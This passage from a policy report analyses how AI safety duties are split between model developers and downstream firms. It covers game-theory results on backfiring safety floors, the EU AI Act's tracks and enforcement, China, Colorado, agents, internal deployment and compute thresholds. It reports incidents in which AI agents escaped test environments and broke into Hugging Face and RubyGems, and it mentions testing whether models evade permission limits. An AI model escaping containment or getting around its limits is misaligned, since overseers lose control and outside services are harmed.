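Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) published a fuller version of the work under the same title, in which each firm also chooses how much to invest in performance, meaning how well the product does its job. They solved this game with an equal split for 105,651 combinations of floors. In another 49,686 games, they also varied the split and let the firms choose it under three bargaining rules. Some floors reduced safety under every rule, but only modestly and within a narrow range. The floors that made both firms better off covered a wider range, and the firms' combined payoff was highest with floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1.0 for the specialist, as in the simpler game.

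The paper also proves that there is always a floor on the specialist alone that backfires if costs are quadratic and both firms would, without regulation, invest in both safety and performance. If the market produces no safety, a floor can't backfire because there is no safety to displace. The printed theorem puts the backfiring floor just below the developer's own contribution, apparently by mistake. In the worked example, a floor of 0.24 would change nothing because the specialist would add 0.25 anyway. The accompanying explanation fits a floor just below the finished product's safety level.

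Regulating the developer alone never backfired. In an illustration with specialists in healthcare, law and finance, it made all three products slightly safer. The one-attribute game shows why, since the specialist adds its usual 0.25 to whatever the developer has done. A floor of 0.5 on the developer therefore brings the product to 0.75. This result depends partly on the assumption that customers value each unit of safety as much as the last. If they cared less about further improvements to an already safe product, the specialist would cut back somewhat, but by less than the developer had added.

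A rule for developers alone has a different weakness, because the developer bears the cost while the specialist gets a safer model for free. In the worked example, the developer would withdraw if its safety floor were higher than about 0.68, so the product's safety could never exceed about 0.93. Floors on both firms could raise it much further.

Safety and performance may also conflict, as when a model refuses so many questions that it becomes less useful. In the 2025 simulations, firms facing this conflict tended to divide the work. Whether the floor applied to the developer alone or the specialist alone, the regulated firm invested in safety and the other invested in performance. When safety work made performance cheaper, the firms sometimes did more than the floors required.

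### How much of this carries over to real regulation

Laufer and colleagues describe their findings as existence results and warn against reading them as policy prescriptions. Their numbers have no units, and nobody has measured where real AI companies would fall on the scale. But a regulator has to know what firms would do without a law to tell whether a floor is weak. A regulator that writes current good practice into law, with a little slack so that most firms already comply, would set the floor roughly in the range where floors backfire.

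The assumption that matters most for the two harms in this report is that safety can be treated as one number. With the 0.38 floor, the finished product loses about a quarter of its safety, but the developer's model loses all of it. For wrong doses, only the finished product's safety matters, because nobody gives a patient a drug based on the bare model's output. For a biological weapon, the model's own safety matters, because an attacker can bypass the start-up's product, and nothing the start-up added would make up for weaker safeguards in the model. But a rule about dose errors gives the developer no obvious reason to cut its safeguards against biological weapons, since the developer can't expect the start-up to replace them. Free-riding should be worst where the two firms' precautions are substitutes, as with some kinds of accuracy.

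The game also assumes that the specialist can only add safety. In a June 2025 revision, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) acknowledge that fine-tuning can reduce it, especially with open weights. This strengthens the case for a safety floor on the finished product, since the specialist could undo some of the developer's safety work even after the developer had met its own floor.

The game assumes perfect enforcement, and the result is quite sensitive to that assumption. At a floor of 0.38, the developer gains only 0.0025 by withdrawing. If there were more than a 4% chance that the specialist would get away with ignoring the floor and adding its usual 0.25, the developer would do better to keep contributing. At a floor of 0.45, that chance would have to be more than 37.5%. Poor enforcement therefore keeps some floors on the specialist from backfiring, but it also undermines the arrangement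 with two floors. If the regulator can police a dozen developers but not thousands of specialists, the developer contributes its 0.5, the specialist adds only 0.25, and the developer ends up worse off than without regulation.

The game partly accounts for reputation because safer products earn more revenue, which reflects customers avoiding products with a bad record. It leaves out any penalty for the developer's own neglect, such as a lawsuit over a faulty model. With the floor at 0.38, an expected penalty of just over 1% of the developer's profit would be enough to stop it from withdrawing. With the floor at 0.49, the penalty would have to be about 31% of profit.

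Liability law might provide such a penalty. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, to the makers of defective components and software. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the provider of a defective model is hard to hold liable under product liability law. It draws on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law to argue that where several parties can reduce a harm, a party not exposed to liability will tend to invest too little in reducing it, which is much the same point as the backfiring result. Liability that fell only on the start-up would have the same defect as a floor that applied only to the start-up.

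Most of the results also concern one developer and one specialist, whereas a real developer sells the same model to many industries. Suppose the developer in the worked example has two equal customers, a hospital-notes firm and a film-recommendation firm. Without regulation it would contribute 0.5, because its work now earns revenue twice, and both products would reach 0.75. If the regulator sets a floor of 0.65 for hospital notes alone, the developer does best by cutting its contribution to 0.25. The hospital product then falls to 0.65 and the unregulated film product to 0.50. The effect shrinks with more unregulated customers, because the developer has proportionately less to gain from cutting back, but regulating one industry still does some damage to products in others.

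Laufer and colleagues think competition between developers could plausibly reduce backfiring too. A start-up that must meet a floor will prefer a supplier whose model needs less work to meet it. Competition would help less if the start-up couldn't tell which model was safer, or if switching were expensive.

The same paper also draws evidence from other industries. Amazon has denied liability for fatal crashes involving its delivery contractors, saying the contractors were responsible, although investigations found that Amazon's own policies had put them under pressure. This resembles the game fairly closely, since the powerful firm is upstream and legal responsibility falls downstream. Labour regulators have responded with the idea of "joint employment", under which the firms that shape a worker's conditions share the duties, much like a floor on each.

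The paper's other main comparison is with early internet services. In the 1990s American courts held the provider Prodigy liable for users' posts because it moderated them, while CompuServe escaped liability because it didn't. Congress then passed Section 230, partly out of concern that such rulings would discourage moderation. The rulings created a perverse incentive, but through a different mechanism from the one in the game. Prodigy was liable because it took precautions, whereas the developer in the game cuts back because someone else has to take them. Neither example measures how much safety a downstream rule displaces, so the size of the effect in AI is still unknown.

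### Competition policy and the supply chain

In Qian, Mehra and Liu's economic model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, too, a policy aimed at one layer changes what firms do in another. One developer sells fine-tuning and access to its AI model, and two downstream firms compete for customers. The paper bears on the allocation of duties only indirectly, because it includes no safety duties and studies consumer surplus, the difference between what customers would be willing to pay and what they do pay.

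If a regulator pushes downstream firms to compete harder on price, each earns less from a better product and has less reason to spend money on fine-tuning, so quality may fall. The paper finds that policies promoting price competition benefit consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, while subsidies for computing benefit them only when these costs are low. Policies that strengthen competition on quality, for instance by stopping firms from exaggerating what their AI products can do, always benefit consumers. They also raise the developer's profit and lower the downstream firms' profits.

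If hospitals treat accuracy as part of quality, a duty on start-ups to publish their rates of dose errors might work like one of these policies. Hospitals could compare products, and the start-ups would have to spend more on fine-tuning to keep up. Some of that money would go to the developer, even though the start-ups had the legal duty, which is a reason to make the developer share the cost of the testing.

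## Duties on the model and duties on its use

A rule that made start-ups publish their rates of dose errors would be a duty on the use of a model. It would address use-level risk, which comes from the setting in which someone uses the model, so it would apply to hospital notes but not to film recommendations, even if the same model wrote both. A rule that makes a developer test whether its model gives real help with a biological weapon is a duty on the model. It addresses model-level risk, which comes from what the model itself can do, so it applies whatever product the model ends up in.

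Legislators sometimes mix up predictive and generative AI. Wang and colleagues point to New York's A6453-B, which defines AI as something that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, although its provisions on the theft of model weights are clearly about generative models. New Mexico's HB 60 makes the opposite mistake by covering systems that generate content but requiring companies to disclose which factors in the data produced an output. That requirement suits a program that scores loan applicants, but makes very little sense for a language model.

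The EU AI Act separates duties on models from duties on their use, but its terms for the two are easy to confuse. "Systemic risk" applies to models. Under the legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, such a risk is specific to the abilities of the most capable general-purpose models and can spread at scale along the value chain. It must also have a significant impact, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has abilities at that level if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

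The Act applies the label "high-risk" to systems, its word for finished products such as a chatbot or a CV-sorting program. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that a system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that EU safety law already covers, or a safety component of one. Alternatively, its intended use may fall in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes scoring exams, sorting job applications and assisting in robotic surgery among its examples.

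A film recommender built on a frontier model is not high-risk, even though the model carries systemic risk. A CV-sorting program is high-risk even if it runs on a small, old model that carries no systemic risk. If a start-up sorts CVs with a frontier model, both sets of rules apply, but to different companies.

### The two tracks of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 53* text requires the developer of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

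None of these duties requires the model to be safe. This fits Wang and colleagues' criticism that rules for general-purpose models are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The uses of such a model have so little in common that a rule covering all of them can only concern technical features, such as size, and does little to address the harm in any one use.

Article 55 adds duties only for models with systemic risk. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a chart by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists four. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, monitor and report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail. It names four risks that every developer in this class must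 assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also asks developers to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories, while X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta signed nothing. Developers that don't sign must prove their compliance some other way.

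Wang and colleagues' complaint is much weaker against Article 55, but that article covers only systemic risk, which is narrower than model-level risk. A tendency to drop decimal points is a fault in the model, yet it probably doesn't threaten society on a large enough scale to count as a systemic risk. The developer then has to document the model but has no clear duty under this track to fix the fault.

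The use track puts the main duties for high-risk systems on the provider, which in the hospital example is the start-up. The provider must manage risks throughout the product's life, design the product so that people can oversee it, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and declare that accuracy in the instructions. The deployer must follow those instructions and, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) puts it, give oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it. *The Conscience Fallacy* approves of rules that follow an action along the chain, but objects that these rules stop at the model and ignore the many contributors who shaped its judgment. The rules do ignore those contributors, though most of them could not have prevented a particular wrong dose.

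It is unclear whether the hospital-notes product would be high-risk. None of the eight listed areas covers ordinary clinical notes, so the answer depends on whether the product is a medical device. If it only writes down what the doctor said, the start-up can argue that it is office software. But in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a program that used patients' data to detect excessive doses, among other things, was a medical device. The automatic dose check, which was the cheapest way to prevent the harm, may therefore bring the product under the strictest rules. A start-up that wanted to avoid those rules would have a reason to leave the check out.

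The Act also bans nine practices outright, such as social scoring, and sets transparency duties for chatbots and synthetic content. The whole timetable now looks like this:

| Rules | Who carries the duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Anyone who supplies or uses the system | February 2025; a ninth ban, on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, from December 2026 |
| All general-purpose models (Article 53) | Developer | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
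| Models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Developer | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency (Article 50) | System provider and deployer | 2 August 2026, with some extra time for existing systems |
| High-risk uses in the eight areas | System provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | System provider and deployer | 2 August 2028 |

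### Information down the chain and complaints back up

The documents that a developer must give to firms building on its model connect the two tracks. Article 53 requires these documents to give the firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, number of parameters, maximum input and output size, licence, how it interacts with outside software, and where its training and testing data came from.

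This list does not include test results, which the developer has to put in separate documentation that regulators can ask to see. A start-up could receive everything in Annex XII and still not know that the model drops decimal points. The general wording about limitations ought to cover a fault the developer knows about, but the start-up would have to win that argument, possibly against a developer that considers its test results a trade secret.

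A 2026 amendment gives some firms a better claim to help from their suppliers. Under the new Article 25(2), as *Regulating AI Agents* describes it, a firm that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one takes over the legal role of provider. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This is much closer to what the hospital-notes start-up needs, although it applies to suppliers of systems, not of bare models. The original provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use, which is easy for a supplier to do.

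Information also has to travel upwards. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a dedicated channel for firms that build on general-purpose models to report developers they suspect of breaking the rules. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, adds that complaints can concern technical documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. The Commission promises to treat reports confidentially, which matters to a start-up that depends on the supplier it is reporting.

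But this channel is for reporting breaches of the law, and most faults aren't breaches. If the developer has handed over every required document and the model still gets doses wrong, the start-up may have no grounds for a complaint. The hospital is further removed, because it isn't a provider and may have no dealings with the developer. Deployers of high-risk systems will eventually have to tell the provider about serious incidents, but that duty is in the postponed part of the Act. Until then, reports of ordinary faults depend on contracts, goodwill and whatever other laws apply to the product.

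### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Office can also fine a developer just for refusing to answer a request for information. Its strongest power is to take a model off the market. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesperson publicly raised the possibility of doing so on 11 September, after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments.

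So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to a report linked by Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the requests went to more than 30 providers and covered protection from security threats, independent testing and monitoring after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that many of the questions concerned copyright.

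By October the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily but that the AI Office found them insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission wanted more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The newsletter also describes an open letter from civil society groups and researchers, who want the Commission to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

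The AI Office needs staff to check those claims. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people in late July. A Commission official told Soares that 38 of the office's 145 staff work on the AI safety team and another 34 in regulation and compliance. Whether the count is 36 or 38, it is well below the 100 or so technical specialists at Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no power to impose fines. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

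A small team can still do useful work if it concentrates on the few developers with the most capable models, as Chloé Touzet of the French organisation SaferAI told Soares it should. Under the Act, it doesn't have to supervise most application builders, because national authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules. But by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had named their single point of contact to the Commission, according to 高's report.

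### What it means that the model track is ahead

The Commission can therefore already fine a developer over its weapons testing, while a company that sells high-risk hospital software has at least a year before its main duties begin. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) attributes the new dates to the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. The Omnibus did not change the Commission's powers over models.

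This order does little damage in the case of the biological weapon, because the developer's duties matter most there and the AI Office can enforce them now. It leaves a gap in the case of the wrong dose. If the notes product is high-risk because it is a medical device, the Act won't require the start-up to reach any particular accuracy, or the hospital to put a competent person in charge of oversight, until August 2028. Medical device law and negligence law still give patients some protection, but those laws existed before the AI Act, and EU lawmakers thought them insufficient.

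The developer's duties don't fill this gap. Article 55 requires work on weapons and cyberattacks, and Article 53 mostly requires paperwork, so neither makes a model more accurate about drugs. When the high-risk rules take effect, the product will have to meet a minimum standard of accuracy, but the model won't. In Laufer and colleagues' game, this arrangement can backfire. The effect should be small here, because the developer has many other customers.

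The delay also gives start-ups less reason to press their suppliers for Article 53 documents, which exist partly to help downstream firms comply with the Act. A start-up that expects no inspection before 2028 may choose a model and design a product around it before learning what it should have asked the supplier.

The case for waiting is still reasonable. The Commission originally tied the delay to the readiness of technical standards, and a duty to be appropriately accurate means little until someone has defined how accurate a medical note must be. The rules might also have gone unenforced, because so few national contact points were in place. The better criticism is that the EU postponed the simple duties along with the difficult ones. A hospital can follow the manufacturer's instructions and name a pharmacist to check unusual doses without a European standard.

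### China and Colorado

China puts the main duties on whoever offers a generative AI service to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, treat this provider as the producer of the content its service generates. The provider must use lawfully obtained training data. When it finds illegal content, it must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

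This design is attractive because the regulator always knows which company to contact. The company serving the public is responsible for both the model and the product, so the regulator doesn't have to decide which one caused a bad answer. But that company may have rented the model and be unable to retrain it. A 2024 technical standard addressed this problem by requiring companies that build on another firm's model to use one already registered with the authorities, so the duty on the service also applies indirectly to the model.

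The Measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A public chatbot that helped someone build a weapon would be covered. A note-writing product sold only to hospitals probably would not be covered. An open-weight model that someone runs at home has no service provider to hold responsible.

Colorado's 2024 AI act instead started from the decision that affects a person. It covered systems that play a substantial part in consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or healthcare, and divided the duties between developers and deployers. Developers had to give deployers documentation about a system's training data, limitations and evaluation, and report discovered discrimination to the state's attorney general and known deployers. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact, tell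 people when it was helping to decide about them, and let them appeal adverse decisions. The legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026 amid arguments about rewriting the act, so the 2024 text is useful as an example of a possible design but may not reflect what companies in Colorado must do today.

The Colorado act's division of labour resembles that of the EU's use track, and its list of what developers must tell deployers is more useful than Annex XII because it includes how the developer evaluated the system. But the act's duties were about discrimination, so they would not have covered a wrong dose that was equally likely for every patient, or a weapon. A company that trained a general-purpose model would have had duties only as the developer of a high-risk system, so the act had no equivalent of Article 55. Wang and colleagues accordingly mention it alongside other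 rules for decision-making systems, which share enough risks for one law to cover them.

### An agent that can prescribe

All these designs assume that someone can separate the risk that comes from the model from the risk that comes from its use. Suppose the start-up turns its notes product into an agent, and a hospital lets the agent enter prescriptions directly. The model is unchanged and makes errors at the same rate. But a wrong dose may now go straight to the pharmacy, whereas before a doctor could catch it in the notes. The additional risk comes from the hospital's permission, the start-up's software and the model's errors together, and removing any one would prevent the harm.

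Testing at one layer can miss this kind of risk. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending business in the company's offices. The first attempt lost money, but the business did much better with improved models and tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. The same system then ran at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Nobody was hurt, but a hospital should not assume an agent that worked well at the supplier's premises will work as well on its wards.

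The EU's rules for models cover part of the problem. The Code of Practice requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them with tools and over long sequences of actions, as well as with single questions. In the weapon example, an agent that can search databases and place orders may help an attacker more than a chatbot that only answers questions. But these tests can't cover combinations of models and tools that customers create later.

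The duties on use depend on how a system is classified. Under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer doesn't help if the provider's other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. This rule closes an obvious loophole, if the final guidelines keep it. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), an agent outside the high-risk categories is mainly subject to transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with AI and marking synthetic content. An agent with permission to delete a company's files or spend its money could fall into this group, although a label would not prevent the damage.

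Even when an agent is high-risk, the duties are hard to apply to it. A start-up can test accuracy by checking a dose against the recording, but *Regulating AI Agents* points out that many of an agent's tasks have no single correct answer. Human oversight is even harder to apply, because a hospital buys an agent partly to avoid checking each step.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* distinguishes the goal, which the user sets, from the means, which the agent chooses. It would keep the organisation that uses the agent primarily responsible and give the other parties a share that reflects their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. For the prescribing agent, the most practical starting point is to limit what it is permitted to do. The hospital can decide that the agent may draft a prescription but not send it, the start-up can build the product to enforce this limit,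 and the developer can test whether the model tries to get around such limits and tell its customers what it finds. The EU already has rules covering most of this arrangement, but only those for the developer are in force.

Supervision is also divided. The AI Office supervises compliance with the transparency rules and the bans when an agent is made by the same company as its underlying model, while national authorities do so for most other agents. OpenAI's own agent would therefore have one main regulator, while a start-up's agent built on OpenAI's model would have two, each of which would see only part of the problem.

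### A model that never leaves the company

A model used only inside the company that trained it has no outside customers, so if the AI Act covers it at all, it will mostly be through the duties on the model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls whether the Act covers such models an open question. The question is important because companies increasingly use their newest models to help develop the next ones. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release.

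The case against coverage starts from the Act's origins in product law. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act relies on concepts such as "placing on the market" and "putting into service", which are hard to apply when an unreleased model affects a real system. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. Article 2(6) excludes AI that a company developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Lawyers quoted in the press have argued that these exemptions put OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests outside the Commission's authority.

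The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties for systemic-risk models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the large training run until retirement. The wording of Article 55 supports this view, since it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, as Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* shows. The Act's preamble also supports it. As the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception covers purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect anyone's rights, but it doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly warns companies not to assume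 that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

These arguments are stronger for some models than for others. It is natural to read the lifecycle duties as covering tests that a developer runs in March on a model it releases in June. A company whose staff use an unreleased model every day to write code for its commercial products can hardly claim that the model's sole purpose is scientific research. A model that exists only for experiments is the most difficult case. The Act also defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU, including the supplier's own use there, and a laboratory in California can argue that it did not do this.

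The Commission may not have to win this argument to deal with the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the break-in, was already on the market, so the Commission can ask OpenAI how it controlled that model without first settling the other model's status. The Commission also holds that OpenAI should have reported an earlier incident, in May, when models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. This suggests that the Commission won't treat testing as a general excuse.

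Even if the duties do apply, the Commission can't use its strongest sanction, withdrawing a model from the market, on a model that never entered it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also just say it has shut down one model and moved on to another. Pandit wants regulators to specify precautions in advance, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed a safety problem. Such an order would have been useful at OpenAI in June 2026, when the warning signs were already there.

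California's S.B. 53 is clearer on this point. As Pistillo notes, it expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The EU could add a similar sentence to Article 55, which would be quicker than waiting for a court to decide whether a model that broke into another company had ever been put into service.

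## Measuring the risk of a model

Article 55 and S.B. 53 apply only to the most advanced models, so regulators need a way to identify those models. Nobody can directly measure how much harm a model could do. A duty that grows with risk therefore needs a measurable proxy that tends to rise with the risk, and a threshold above which the duty applies.

Many laws use numerical thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites the closer supervision of American banks once they hold $250 billion in assets and the limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products. A bank's size is only a rough guide to how much damage its failure would do, while the lead content of a toy is a much more direct measure of the danger. The measures available for AI models fall somewhere between the two.

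A good proxy for a model's risk tracks that risk closely. Developers also have to know its value early enough to act, since they can't filter the training data after the model is trained. Outsiders should be able to check the value easily. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies judge for themselves whether it applied to them, and many showed no sign of complying. Finally, it should be hard for a developer to lower the value without lowering the risk. No measure now available does well on all four criteria.

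### Counting operations

The usual stand-in is training compute, the number of additions and multiplications that computers perform to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The standard estimate for a language model is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N includes only those.

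Suppose the model behind the hospital-notes product has 400 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which is about the same size. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time gives the same total. For example, 16,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations in 65 days. A cloud provider that rented out the chips could also do this calculation, and a regulator could use the result to check the developer's figure.

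Compute is a plausible stand-in because a language model's performance improves fairly predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe thresholds based on it as "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". The main ones are:

| Line (FLOP) | Where it applies | What it triggers | Parameters needed to reach it with 15 trillion tokens |
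|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU, Commission guidelines | Documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models | 1.1 billion |
| 10^25 | EU, Article 51 | Presumption of systemic risk, and so the Article 55 duties | 111 billion |
| 10^26 | California, S.B. 53 | Duties for frontier developers | 1.1 trillion |
| 10^26 | South Korea, AI Basic Act | Risk assessment, mitigation and incident monitoring | 1.1 trillion |

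The example model is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and below the Californian and South Korean thresholds, so EU law would require its developer to test whether it can help with weapons, but the other two laws would not.

The EU uses a threshold of 10^23 FLOP of training compute to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The model must also be able to generate language, or to turn text into images or video, so a chess program doesn't qualify however much compute it used. The threshold is very low, and at least 324 models were probably above it by May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). A threshold this low is tolerable because the duties it triggers are mostly paperwork.

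In the United States, the 10^26 threshold has remained in use after several of the rules that included it failed or were withdrawn. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models above it to report to the government, until President Trump rescinded the order. S.B. 1047 combined it with a training cost threshold of $100 million, and S.B. 53 now uses it. South Korea's law leaves the number to a government decree, which sets the same figure.

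The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below it. It may consider factors such as test results, the size of the training data and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models below the threshold that may pose this risk.

### What the count misses

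The amount of compute used to train a model doesn't show what kind of model it is. Epoch AI's list of models probably above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP includes the video generators Sora and Veo, which would be of little use to someone planning a biological attack. Epoch AI also searched for biology models above the threshold and found none. A specialised biology model could be much more relevant to such an attack than a video generator, but the threshold would not cover it.

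Training compute also becomes a less reliable measure of risk over time, because developers find ways to reach the same level of ability with less of it. Suppose they need only a third as much each year. A model that takes 10^25 FLOP today could be matched with about 3 × 10^24 next year and 10^24 the year after. Supporters of a fixed compute threshold usually reply that it still catches new abilities when they first appear, because the leading developers use the same improvements and keep their training runs large. But it misses the models that later reach those abilities with less compute. Instructions for growing a pathogen are just as dangerous when they come from one of these later models, although by then the regulator should at least know what to test for.

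Developers can also move computation from training to run time. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and its developer trains it to do this well. Epoch AI reports that since the first such models appeared in September 2024, the best score on a capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of computation at run time usually reduces the computation needed for training by a factor of about 100. On that estimate, a model trained with 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP could match the example model while falling far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

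A law can easily include the computation used to teach a model to reason, because that teaching is part of training. Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, and S.B. 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Computation at run time is harder to count because it happens after release and customers decide how much to buy. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to count it anyway.

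The cost of this extra computation gives little protection against the worst misuse. If an ordinary answer costs 1p, a thousandfold increase makes it £10. That would add about £100 million to the annual cost of a product that writes ten million hospital notes a year, but an attacker who needs only a few good answers could easily afford it. It would be better to have developers test their models with a generous run-time budget, since no one can tell from a training figure what a determined user might get out of them.

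A developer might also try to stay under the line by splitting or reusing its work. If it trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^24, the word "cumulative" should put the total over the EU's line. Pistillo and Villalobos found the American executive order less clear about fine-tuning, and recommended counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. (Whether the count should include further training by a different company is a question about modifiers.)

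Reusing existing models is a more serious loophole. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, which Pistillo and Villalobos think can cut the compute required by a factor of up to ten. Enlarging a trained model and training it further saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. A model that would have taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch might take only 5 × 10^24 by distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators account for these savings when applying the threshold. But an average correction will be wrong for many individual models, and the paper acknowledges that its estimates come from experiments other researchers designed for different purposes. A developer that distils a rival's model may also not know how much compute the rival used.

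### A line that catches more models every year

A fixed line also covers more models as computing power gets cheaper and budgets grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total computing power available for AI, estimated how much of it would go into training, and divided that among models of different sizes according to past patterns. These are their median forecasts for the cumulative number of models, with 90% ranges:

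| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Early counts are consistent with the forecast. About 30 public models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. A few months later Epoch AI had identified 33 and could not rule out another 22, so the count was already within the range forecast for the end of that year. Kumar and Manning also report that their method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they fitted it to data that included those years.

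Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the total has since reached the 77 forecast for the end of 2026. Epoch AI has to estimate most of the figures, and it rated only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision. Where it inferred compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model listed at 1.5 × 10^25 could easily be on either side of the EU's threshold. Compute is therefore easy to check only for a regulator that can demand records.

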